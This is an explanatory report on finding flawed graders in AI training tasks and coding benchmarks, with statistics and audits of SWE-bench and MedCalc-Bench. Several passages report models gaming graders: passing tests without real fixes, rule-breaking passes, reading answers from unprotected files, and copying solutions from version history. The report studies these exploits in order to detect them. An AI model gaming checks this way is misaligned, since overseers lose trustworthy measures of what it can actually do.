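A sudden rise in reward may mean that the model has found an exploit. The Avalon-M1 sampler already calculates a useful measure of this for each environment:

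jump = (mean reward now − mean reward at the previous step) / recent standard deviation

A team could use a jump in a task's pass rate (the share of rollouts that the grader accepts) as an alarm for exploits, but the rate would also jump when the model learns a real skill or somebody repairs the grader. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after a revision of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, pass rates on three tasks rose from 5% to between 67% and 80%. The alarm would also miss an exploit that the model uses from the first step, because the reward would be high throughout.

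Auditors can compare the reward with results on held-out tasks, which the model does not train on. If the reward keeps rising while held-out results stay flat, the model may be learning to satisfy the grader without getting better at the work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed that records true success separately from the reward. Cheating began around the time true success levelled off in two models and fell in others.

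The held-out tasks need a different and better grader. If the team holds out 20 spreadsheet tasks that use the same script with the blank-cell bug, empty sheets will pass those too, and both curves will rise together. A clear gap doesn't identify the faulty task unless the team measures the gap for each task family. The absence of a gap is also only weak evidence that the grader works, since the faulty tests in the Python study that Gupta and Joshi describe did not lower accuracy on fresh problems.

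### Tasks that models never solve

When every rollout fails, the task may be very hard, or the grader may be rejecting correct work. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to separate these explanations using the development records of a later Terminal-Bench. Of 639 tasks, 125 had no honest pass. They sorted the 125 by asking a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first that settled the matter:

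1. The author's own solution failed on 14 tasks.
2. Technical failures accounted for at least half the failed attempts on another 8.
3. Models could pass another 4 only by exploiting the grader.
4. On 78 of the rest, the author's solution passed every time anyone ran it, so these may simply be hard.
5. The records did not settle the remaining 21.

At least 26 of the 125, or 21%, therefore had something wrong, and the unsettled cases could raise that to 38%. The 78 are not all sound either. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the author's solution, and a grader that rejects every other correct solution would still pass that check. In the median task, for example, a reference solution that prints "2" would pass without showing whether the grader accepts "2.0".

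Running the author's solution and an empty submission takes almost no reviewer time, so the team should do both for every task before anyone starts reading. Tasks that still have no passes may deserve a lower priority than their P suggests, because the model learns nothing when every rollout fails and the team wastes only compute. A task that the model solves occasionally can do more damage, because if its grader accepts only one format, the few accepted rollouts teach the model that format and discourage correct work in others.

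A low pass rate also doesn't show whether a task has false accepts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, a broken environment left the grader for one document-formatting task without the correct answer to compare against, so the grader accepted wrong work. The task's pass rate was 53.3%, which would not have attracted attention. It fell to 36.7% after the repair.

### Two reviews of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the grader runs tests written for the original fix. People have reviewed these tasks twice, and the second review started from a model's failures.

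OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks. Three developers independently rated each task, looking for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the candidates, and OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 tasks from the rest.

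OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the second review. OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to be seriously flawed:

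- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. One description covered a single problem, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

Assuming the engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, even if the other 362 are all sound. The true share could be much higher, because the audit excluded the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

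Those are also the tasks most likely to contain false accepts. If a test suite lets wrong solutions through, o3 passes more often, and the task is less likely to be among the 138. Choosing tasks by failure therefore helps find false rejects, but finding false accepts requires a different signal.

This method also misses some false rejects, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes.

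All 82 flawed tasks had passed the three-person review in 2024. The later audit assigned at least twice as many people to each task and focused on tasks that a capable model kept failing. Its standard may also have been stricter, so we can't use the two reviews to estimate how likely the original reviewers were to catch a flaw. Still, a set can contain many flaws even after three people have approved every task in it.

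*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, gives a rare indication of how much such signals miss. It reports two audits of 731 programming tasks. One examined failed attempts by four combinations of model and software, with a machine judge reviewing them first, and flagged 54 tasks. The other compared the tasks' instructions with their tests and had missed 39 of those 54.

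Then they reviewed the whole set. In total, they repaired or removed 141 tasks, mainly because the tests required something that the instructions never stated. Most of the repairs were small, such as adding an exact value to the instructions. Confirmed flags from the two audits led to only 47 of the 141, or a third, and the final review led to the other 94.

### Tasks that weak models pass and strong ones fail

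Stronger models should do better on a sound task. If weaker models pass and stronger ones fail, the grader may be penalising something the stronger models do. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to choose questions for experts to check.

They start with a table of results that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 wherever the grader marked the answer correct. They assume that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark measures about its ability. It follows that results obey the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

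P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Since the chance of success rises with θ on every question, models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways:

- Item-total correlation compares the results on one question with the models' total scores.
- Tetrachoric correlation compares two questions at a time. It treats each pass or fail as a sign of an underlying continuous ability and estimates how closely the two abilities are related. The question's score is its average correlation with all the others.
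- The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.

If the assumptions hold, none of the three should be negative, except through sampling noise. A low or negative value flags the question, and experts read the most suspicious questions first.

Suppose 80 models attempt two questions. Ten pass both, 30 pass only the first, 30 pass only the second, and ten fail both. The tetrachoric correlation has the same sign as 10 × 10 − 30 × 30 = −800, so it is negative. One such pair may mean nothing, but a negative average over hundreds of pairs is worth investigating. In one real case, a school mathematics question gave prices in dollars and cents, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation were marked wrong.

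In each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 questions ranked most suspicious by tetrachoric correlation. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. An earlier review of GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark that includes the price question, had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid, so about 9% of questions picked at random would have been invalid. The signals also led the expert to 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier review had missed.

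The 84% figure is precision, the share of flagged questions that are really flawed. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all flawed questions that the method flags. Finding 42 flawed questions means a recall of 84% if the benchmark contains 50 of them, but 8.4% if it contains 500. On GSM8K, where at least 88 questions are invalid, a list of 50 can include at most 57% of them. Truong and colleagues measured recall against those 88 labels. Each method found many invalid questions early in its list and few later, and no single method found them all.

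This approach is harder to use on training tasks. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, but a training team may have only one model and some earlier versions of it. Those versions resemble one another, so they add little independent evidence. The approach also assumes that all the tasks measure a single ability, which is doubtful for a set that mixes spreadsheets, programming and customer support. Results on a sound task that needs an unusual skill could correlate weakly with results on the rest, so the team should at least calculate the statistics separately for each kind of work.

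The statistics also depend on models getting different results, because no correlation can be calculated for a task that every model passes or every model fails. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes the same limit in quality checks that compare models. Engineers reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks from its coding benchmarks and rated six as poor, four of them because the instructions were unclear or incomplete. Comparing models can't detect such a problem when it lowers every model's pass rate equally.

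### Do false accepts raise pass rates?

A suspiciously high pass rate might mean that weak tests are accepting wrong work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for these false accepts directly and then checked whether they showed up in the scores.

Rajan had a language model write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each patch against the task's own tests. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 tasks (29%), nine on the first attempt and five more in two further rounds that used the error logs. On R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training, wrong patches passed on 4 of 16 tasks after a single attempt each. These samples are small and, if treated as random, would give ranges of 18% to 42% and 10% to 50%. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified.

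Next, Rajan analyzed the published results of 134 models on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the models scored on average 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the 35 others (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). The difference was in the same direction for 123 of the 134 models.

That interval is much too narrow for a claim about tasks in general. Rajan's calculation combines the 134 models as if they were separate studies, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks are easier in some way that the difficulty ratings don't capture, nearly every model will do better on them, and adding more models won't correct the error.

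Working backwards shows how much this matters. A margin of 2.34 points from 134 models implies a margin of roughly 2.34 × √134, or 27 points, for a typical single model. Dividing by √134 would be justified if each model had faced its own random selection of tasks. A rough alternative is to treat the tasks as the sample. Suppose average pass rates vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is an assumption and not a figure from the study. The standard error of the difference is then

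30 × √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 9.5 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +33 points. The results would then be compatible with no difference at all. Rajan also reports that a standard measure of disagreement between studies, I², is 0%. This is no independent confirmation, since results that share the same tasks will naturally agree.

The count of accepted patches doesn't depend on this comparison, because a wrong patch that passes is a false accept whatever the pass rate. But pass rates look like a weak guide for choosing tasks with this kind of flaw. Even if the 14-point difference is real, a 30-point spread between ordinary tasks would hide it in most individual cases.

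### Flaws that no model has exploited

A flaw in a grader doesn't affect rewards until a model exploits it, however serious the flaw may be. In the median task, for example, the log looks the same as it would with a sound grader until a rollout tries the lookup table.

Different models also find different flaws. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records for cheating. It found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. It found no such case among the four other models, so a team with only those four models' results would have had no reason to suspect those tasks. On a security benchmark, however, several models exploited the same loopholes.

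*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports a starker comparison, in which GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 tasks taken from the original SWE-Bench Pro. Only 2 of the older model's passes broke the rules, compared with 71 of the newer model's. A team that looked only at the scores would have missed this change. GPT-6 Astra then passed 96 of the tasks with no violations, which shows that one model's lack of violations doesn't prove that the tasks are safe for another.

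Careful human review can leave the same gap. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified found that agents could look up information about later versions of the code in the project's history. The developers who approved those tasks in 2024 had been asked mainly about the descriptions and tests, but this loophole was in the surrounding files.

CAISI advises checking for cheating again whenever a new model is tested. The team can do the same with each stronger version of its own model, and raise P for tasks that the model now passes in a different way. If the team gives all 250 targeted reviews to tasks with suspicious rewards, only the 150 random reviews will reach tasks whose rewards look normal.

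## Using similarity between tasks to extend one finding to many

If a reviewer finds the blank-cell bug in one spreadsheet task, all 400 tasks that use the same comparison script may have it. To act on such a finding, the team needs to know which tasks share code or origins and needs a quick way to check whether a flaw in one task also occurs in others.

### Why shared graders come first

Suppose the training log makes one task look so suspicious that the team puts its chance of a flaw at 60%. Nothing looks wrong with a script that grades 400 tasks, and the team puts the chance of a flaw there at 5%. The expected number of flawed tasks behind each is:

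- suspicious task: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- shared script: 0.05 × 400 = 20

Even if the script takes ten times as long to read, reviewing it finds an expected 2 flawed tasks per 45 minutes, more than three times as many as reviewing the suspicious task. If the reading times are equal, the guess of 5% could also be far too high without changing the order, since the expected numbers only become equal at 0.15%. At 5%, reviewing any grader shared by more than 12 tasks finds more expected flawed tasks than reviewing the suspicious task.

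The 20 is an average. The review finds nothing nineteen times in twenty, because the script is sound, and uncovers 400 flawed tasks the other time.

The calculation also assumes that a flaw in the script affects every task that uses it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that check answers to mathematics problems. One of them accepts any number within 0.01% of the correct answer. It therefore accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Only 16% of the correct answers in the test were that large. If a flaw in the shared script affected only 16% of the 400 tasks, the expected number would fall from 20 to 3.2, which is still about five times 0.6.

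### Building the families

The team should group tasks by grader code first, because that code determines the reward. The other groupings help where graders differ but may have inherited the same mistake.

| Group tasks by | What it catches | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader code | Bugs in shared scripts and libraries | Tasks use the same code with different settings |
| Template | A check missing from every variant | Someone edited one variant by hand |
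| Source repository | Leaked solutions, broken set-up files | A large project mixes unrelated kinds of test |
| Author or vendor | Habits, such as never testing an empty submission | One vendor may employ many authors |
| Text or code embeddings | Copied tasks with no record of their origin | Similar wording hides different graders |

A program can do most of the first grouping by listing the files each grader loads and matching identical ones. It should also match the graders' settings. Xin gave two configurations of the same library correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, and the configurations disagreed on 49.9% of them, so tasks that use those two configurations belong in different families.

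A family can be too broad even when all its tasks use the same grader with the same settings. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which one judging model grades 500 tasks. On 72 tasks the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. Because the tasks share a judge, the team knows what to test for, but it still has to test each task to learn which ones are affected.

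Grouping tasks by source is easy, but it requires evidence that tasks from the same source tend to share flaws. Rajan, for example, tested tasks from only two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, so finding hackable tasks only in those two doesn't show that the other projects have fewer.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings can find reworded copies that no file comparison would match, but it can also group tasks that merely share a subject. For example, two AppWorld templates involve the payment app Venmo, but the tests for one accept a duplicate payment request, while the tests for the other reject a duplicate transaction. Embedding the grader's code as well as the task's instructions reduces this problem, though two graders can still differ by a single line that matters.

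A task can belong to several of these groups, and the team should record each one. When the team reports results, it counts each task once, under its grader-code family.

### Turning a flaw into a search

The team can then work through the families in five steps:

1. Review two tasks from each family, choosing ones that differ as much as possible.
2. Confirm any flaw by running the grader, and write the flaw down as a pattern that a program can search for.
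3. Run the search over all 6,000 tasks, including those outside the family.
4. Check some of the matches by hand, and a few tasks in the family that did not match.
5. Widen or narrow the family, and the pattern, to fit what the checks show.

Two reviews in each of 60 families take 90 of the 187.5 hours left for targeted review. The second review helps catch flaws that affect only part of a family. If a flaw affects 16% of a family's tasks, there is a 16% chance that one randomly chosen task has it and a 29% chance that at least one of two does. Reading the shared code improves the odds of finding the flaw, because a careful reader may spot a loose tolerance regardless of the answer to the task they are reviewing.

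A pattern can describe code or behaviour. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) used code patterns to examine benchmarks written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It pairs a list of defect types with static checkers, which are programs that inspect code without running it. According to Xin, these checkers produced 4,833 findings in five benchmarks. Xin's own method tests behaviour by changing a correct answer in a way that can't affect its meaning, such as adding a full stop, and recording whether the grader still accepts it. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the wrongful rejections by one widely used grader in its default configuration.

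For the blank-cell bug, the code pattern might be "skips blank cells while comparing tables", and the behavioural pattern might be "accepts an empty sheet". Suppose the code search matches all 400 tasks in the spreadsheet family and 60 others. The reviewers check ten randomly chosen matches from each group. All ten spreadsheet tasks have the bug, but only three of the other ten do. The remaining seven use graders that skip blank cells only after checking that the sheet isn't empty.

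Wilson's formula gives a range of 11% to 60% for the share of real flaws among the 60 outside matches, so the team shouldn't repair or delete all 60 on this evidence. It can add the missing condition to the pattern and search again, or submit an empty sheet to all 460 graders, which settles most cases without further reading. Any confirmed matches outside the spreadsheet family probably come from a copied script, and the team should add those tasks to the family.

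Unchecked matches can be very misleading. *Veritas* describes a machine audit of the graders for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code. A language model reported 715 problems that cited real code, but only 158 of them (22%) survived an independent attempt to refute them. Most of the rest described intended behaviour or exaggerated the problem. A narrow search for one confirmed bug should do better, but the blank-cell example shows that it can also flag sound graders.

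Searching the whole set is worthwhile because the same kinds of mistake turn up in unrelated code. Zarov and colleagues fixed leaks of reference answers in 60 repositories. Zhong and colleagues saw similar exploits across benchmarks, including reading answers from unprotected files and replacing system programs. They reused repairs from one task on others.

### How closely flaws follow shared code

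Abrich's study of AppWorld and WorkArena gives direct evidence on whether a flaw in one task predicts flaws in related tasks. The method adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. Abrich started from a correct solution to each task and made one edit by hand, such as leaving out the last action, changing a value or repeating the last action. Software then ran the edited solution in the simulated app from a fresh start. A separate check inspected the saved data before the benchmark's own unmodified grader ran. A pass from the grader counted as a confirmed false accept only if the separate check had established the unwanted effect.

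That check removed most of the apparent flaws. When Abrich repeated the last action in 48 AppWorld tasks, the graders accepted 39 runs. In 33 of these, the repetition added nothing the check could count, for example when an agent followed the same artist twice. The other six produced the duplicate payment requests and duplicate songs described earlier.

The 48 tasks come from 16 templates, with three variants of each, and the results followed the templates:

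| Effect of repeating the last action | Templates | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No additional change counted | 11 | 33 |
| Extra change, and the tests reject it | 3 | 9 |
| Extra change, and the tests accept it | 2 | 6 |

Across both benchmarks, Abrich compared 109 groups of runs in which variants of one template received the same edit. In 107 of them, every variant got the same verdict, so testing one variant is usually enough to check for a given flaw. Because variants agree so often, the design effect is large, and the 48 tasks give little more information about a flaw rate than 16 independent tasks would.

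The link between the two faulty AppWorld templates is looser. Their tests are separate pieces of code, but both compare records in a way that discards duplicates. The payment tests put the new requests into a dictionary, where a second request to the same person overwrites the first. The song tests use a set, which keeps only one copy of each song. A search for the payment code would miss the song tests, so the team would need a pattern for the underlying mistake, such as "compares new records through a dictionary or set and never counts them".

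In WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, the flaw is in code that the form-filling tasks share. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent changes a field not mentioned in the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the grader reads it. Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with one correct run and one that also filled in an extra field. Technical problems left 48 pairs unresolved. The grader accepted the extra field in all 36 remaining pairs.

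Those 36 pairs cover only two of the four form templates. The other two probably have the same flaw because they use the same script, but the study did not confirm this. Which faulty runs the grader catches also depends on when it is called. When Abrich called it after every field instead of once at the end, it caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and all four that filled a drop-down menu last. It still accepted all eight that filled a text field or a link to another record last. A modified grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

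The study supports the conclusion that once someone finds a flaw in a template, the template's other variants very probably have it too. Neither result measures how common flaws are, because Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code. Six AppWorld tasks out of 48 therefore doesn't mean that 12.5% of such tasks are flawed.

### Reviewing the neighbours of a flawed task

Some flaws, such as an ambiguity in the instructions that only a person would notice, are hard to express as a pattern. Each time a reviewer finds one, the team can review related tasks too, a method statisticians call adaptive cluster sampling.

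*Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) illustrates the method with a map of 400 squares, where objects such as animals are clustered in a few squares. A surveyor inspects 10 squares at random. Whenever an inspected square contains an object, the surveyor also inspects the squares next to it, continuing until the edge of the cluster. In this example, the sample grows from 10 squares to 45. For training tasks, a task's neighbours are the other tasks in the same family.

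Reviewing the rest of a family after finding a flawed task in it finds more flaws, but the raw share of flawed tasks in the final sample is no longer a fair estimate of the rate in the whole set. Suppose 1,000 tasks fall into 100 families of ten, and ten families are entirely flawed while the other 90 are entirely sound, so the true rate is 10%. Reviewing 50 tasks at random finds five flawed ones on average. If these five belong to different families, reviewing the other nine tasks in each family adds 45 more flawed tasks. The sample then has 50 flawed tasks out of 95, or 53%.

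The bias here is upward because flawed tasks bring in flawed neighbours, but it can also be downward. If each family instead contained exactly one flawed task, the same five finds would bring in 45 sound tasks, and the raw rate would be 5 in 95, or about 5%.

The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from the 50 random reviews alone, which gives 5 in 50, or 10%. Thompson also derives estimates that use the additional reviews. One of them divides the number of flawed tasks in each family found by the probability that the random reviews would hit at least one of them:

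estimated flawed tasks = Σ mⱼ / πⱼ, where πⱼ = 1 − C(N − mⱼ, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of tasks in the set, n is the number of random reviews, and mⱼ is the number of flawed tasks in family j. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tasks from N. With N = 1,000, n = 50 and mⱼ = 10 for every family, π is about 0.40. If the reviews find five families, the estimate is 5 × 10 / π, or about 124 flawed tasks. If they find four, it is about 99. Over many samples, the estimates average to the true number, 100.

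For a yes-or-no question like "is this task flawed?", the extra reviews may improve the estimate less than the same number of randomly chosen reviews would. Thompson compared the method with ordinary random sampling at the same expected number of inspections. On a yes-or-no version of a 400-square map, the method's estimate had 1.7 times the variance of random sampling when the surveyor started with 10 squares, and the two were equal only when the surveyor started with 50. When the surveyor instead counted objects, which were packed into 9 of the squares, random sampling had between 2.8 and 13.9 times the variance of the method. A team that counts wrong rewards per task might see a similar benefit if a few task families produce most of them.

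Neighbours usually take less time to review because the reviewer already knows the grader. At an assumed ten minutes each, the 45 extra reviews above take 7.5 hours, compared with 37.5 hours for the first 50. But in the spreadsheet family, one finding would trigger 399 more reviews, which would take 66.5 hours at the same rate. The team should therefore use a search wherever it can write one, and cap the number of neighbours that reviewers read.

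### Do flaws gather in a few places?

If most flaws lie in a few families, the team should go back to families where it has already found some. Software engineers have studied whether faults cluster this way in modules, the separate parts of a program. In the best-known study, *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) examined two releases of a large commercial system. Andersson and Runeson later repeated the study on three projects. In *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) added five releases of a telephone system and compared the results.

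| Study | Share of pre-release faults in the worst 20% of modules | Share of post-release faults in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 60% | 80–100% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 63–70% | 59–74% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63–80% | 39–62% |

Module size explains only a little of this concentration of faults. In the five telephone releases, the 20% of modules with the most pre-release faults contained 23% to 32% of the code. Weyuker and Ostrand, in *Identifying fault-prone files in large industrial software systems*, predicted which files would have the most faults. Across 170 releases of nine systems, those files contained most of the bugs.

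The studies disagree on whether past faults predict later ones. In Fenton and Ohlsson's two releases, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterward, so the modules that looked worst early on mostly turned out well. In the telephone releases, the figures were only 2% to 26%. Galinac Grbac and colleagues point to uneven review and testing as a possible reason for such conflicts. Thorough testers may have found many of a module's faults early and left few to find later.

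Counting repairs can also exaggerate how concentrated defects are. Walkinshaw and Minku (2018) analysed 100 GitHub projects in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* On average, the most frequently repaired 20% of files were involved in about 80% of bug fixes. But most fixes changed several files, and when Walkinshaw and Minku counted every file in those fixes, the median share of a project's files rose from 20% to 32%. They suspect that many of the most-repaired files are not especially faulty but have so many connections that programmers must adjust them whenever something else changes. They conclude that even if a team could predict these files, "focussing on them would probably be misguided."

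Flaws can look concentrated in the team's own results even when they aren't. Of the 30 flawed tasks in its random sample, about 20 lie outside the spreadsheet family. If those 20 were scattered by chance over the other 59 families, most families would have none, and the worst 12 would still contain about 15 of them, or 75%. The same effect can't explain Fenton and Ohlsson's pre-release result, because their first release had about 12 faults per module, and random scatter would put only about 28% of those faults in the worst fifth of modules.

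Uneven attention adds to the problem, because reviewers tend to find more flaws in the families they review more. If they find 12 flawed tasks in 40 reviews of one family and 1 flawed task in 3 reviews of another, the first family has 12 times as many known flaws but a slightly lower rate, 30% against 33%. The team should therefore record every review, including those that found nothing, and compare families by flaws per review. The rates are comparable only if reviewers chose the tasks in both families the same way. Three reviews are also far too few to show that the second family is worse, so the next few hours may be better spent there than on the first family.

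## Screening every task by machine and sending people the doubtful ones

After 150 random reviews and two reviews in each of the 60 families, the team has 130 reviews left and about 5,730 tasks that nobody has read. A machine can read all of them. In a screening funnel, a filter that takes little compute checks every task, language models investigate the tasks it flags, and people review the tasks that remain flagged. Truong and colleagues, for example, tried a machine check before their experts' review.

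### What each stage can lose

The filter might test each grader on an empty submission, search its code for known bugs, and have a language model compare the instructions with the tests. The investigators are model-based agents that spend longer on each flagged task. They run the grader, read rollouts, and try to produce wrong work that passes or correct work that fails. People also have to check the evidence these agents produce, since 65 of 105 machine-written tests in Rajan's study failed on the correct solution.

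Each stage works only on what the previous one passes on, so the losses multiply. Suppose the filter flags 1,500 of the 6,000 tasks, including 600 of the 1,200 flawed ones. The investigators pass on 80% of those 600, and reviewers recognise the flaw in 60% of the flawed tasks they read. Even if reviewers had time to read their whole queue, they would find only 288 of the 1,200 flawed tasks, or 24%.

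| Stage | Flawed tasks lost | How to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 600 | Have people review random tasks from the whole set |
| Investigators | 120 | Have people review random tasks that the investigators dismissed |
| Reviewers | 192 | Have a second person review some tasks, or plant known flaws |

False alarms are easy to notice because they waste reviewers' time. A flawed task that the filter passes never reaches a reviewer, so the team has to look for it.

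Reviewers found 30 flawed tasks among the 150 in the random sample, so the team can estimate the filter's recall by checking how many of those 30 it flagged. If it flagged 15, its recall is about 50%, and Wilson's formula gives a range of 33% to 67%. This estimate covers only flaws that reviewers can recognise.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro that screened tasks this way. The benchmark has 731 public programming tasks, taken from the history of real software projects. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

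An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, then carried out several independent investigations of each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell whether a programmer could fill the gaps in a task's description by looking at nearby files. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision.

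Five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They judged each one from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the machine's analysis.

| Group | Tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Judged broken by the agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Judged broken by the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |
| Not flagged, so in neither review | 445 | 60.9% |

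OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The faults included tests that were too strict or too weak and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

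The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI points out that the engineers more often saw several problems in one task, which the agents' labels undercounted. The gap may also exist because the machine analysis drew on records of failed attempts, which are a poor guide to weak tests.

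That would affect the filter as well, so the 445 unflagged tasks may include many with weak tests. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed any of them, and the 30% estimate in effect counts them all as sound. If 10% were flawed, those 45 or so tasks and the engineers' 249 would together make up about 40% of the benchmark. Reviewing a random 60 of the 445 would have added about a fifth to the engineers' work. If all 60 had been sound, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 5% of the 445, or 22 tasks, for the uncounted flaws.

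Other audits suggest that some of the unflagged tasks are also faulty. When Dan and colleagues reviewed the same 731 tasks, their two preliminary audits had led them to only a third of the tasks they eventually repaired or removed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post from February 2026, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks and lists lenient tests among the most common faults. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

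VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on another random draw, this one by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 tasks and had a model judge the results. Measured against that model's verdicts, SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. These rates are per rollout, not per task, and any mistakes by the judging model affect them.

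OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were judged broken in both of its reviews. One list has 200 tasks and the other has 249, both drawn from the same 286, so they share at least 163 tasks (200 + 249 − 286) and at most 200. The 74% overlap that OpenAI reports refers to the kinds of problem the two reviews found, though The Decoder describes it more loosely as agreement in 74% of cases.

The audit also can't show how often the engineers called a sound task broken, because the filter had already flagged every task they saw. Mixing some unflagged tasks into their queue would have tested both the engineers' judgment and the filter.

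A funnel can also miss kinds of flaws that its checks don't cover. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version history. OpenAI's four categories cover descriptions and tests, so this leak falls outside them.

### Fifty cases for the physicians

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for pneumonia severity. GPT-4 helped produce the answer key by extracting facts from the notes, and scripts then calculated the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used machine checks to decide which of the 1,047 test answers physicians should see.

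They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro audit each recorded answer and its derivation five times. At least four of the five runs found a clinically important error in 279 answers, or 26.6%. The errors included an albumin reading that GPT-4 had apparently taken from the haemoglobin result, and a script that counted part of a coma score twice.

Next, the same model calculated each score five times without seeing the recorded answer, and the team generally required four matching results. This settled 887 cases. In 220 of them, the new answer differed from the recorded one by more than 5%, and in another 66 the notes did not allow a valid calculation. These 286 cases (by coincidence, the same number as OpenAI's filter flagged) make up 27.3% of the test set.

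To build the physicians' queue, the team ranked cases by how much the two answers disagreed. They drew 50 from the ranked list and gave each to one physician, who worked out the score without seeing either answer. The recorded answer agreed with the physician's in 10 of the 50 cases, and the recalculated answer in 37.

The physicians therefore contradicted the key in 40 cases, which is strong evidence that the screen found real errors. But their review doesn't confirm the 27% figure for the whole test set. The ranking favoured large disagreements, so the 80% error rate may not hold for the other 236 flagged cases, and the physicians reviewed none of the 761 unflagged ones.

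Those 761 include 160 cases on which the five runs could not agree. These were arguably the most doubtful cases in the set, but no physician saw any of them. Ye and colleagues expect errors to be more common among them, yet in an appendix they treat all 761 as cases where the old and new answers nearly match, which can only be true of the other 601. If the recorded answers were wrong in all 160 cases as well as in the 286, the error rate would be 43%.

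The two machine checks produced similar totals, 26.6% and 27.3%, but the agreement is weak evidence that the totals are right because both checks used the same model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that if the model misread a scoring rule in every run, a vote among the runs would not correct the error.

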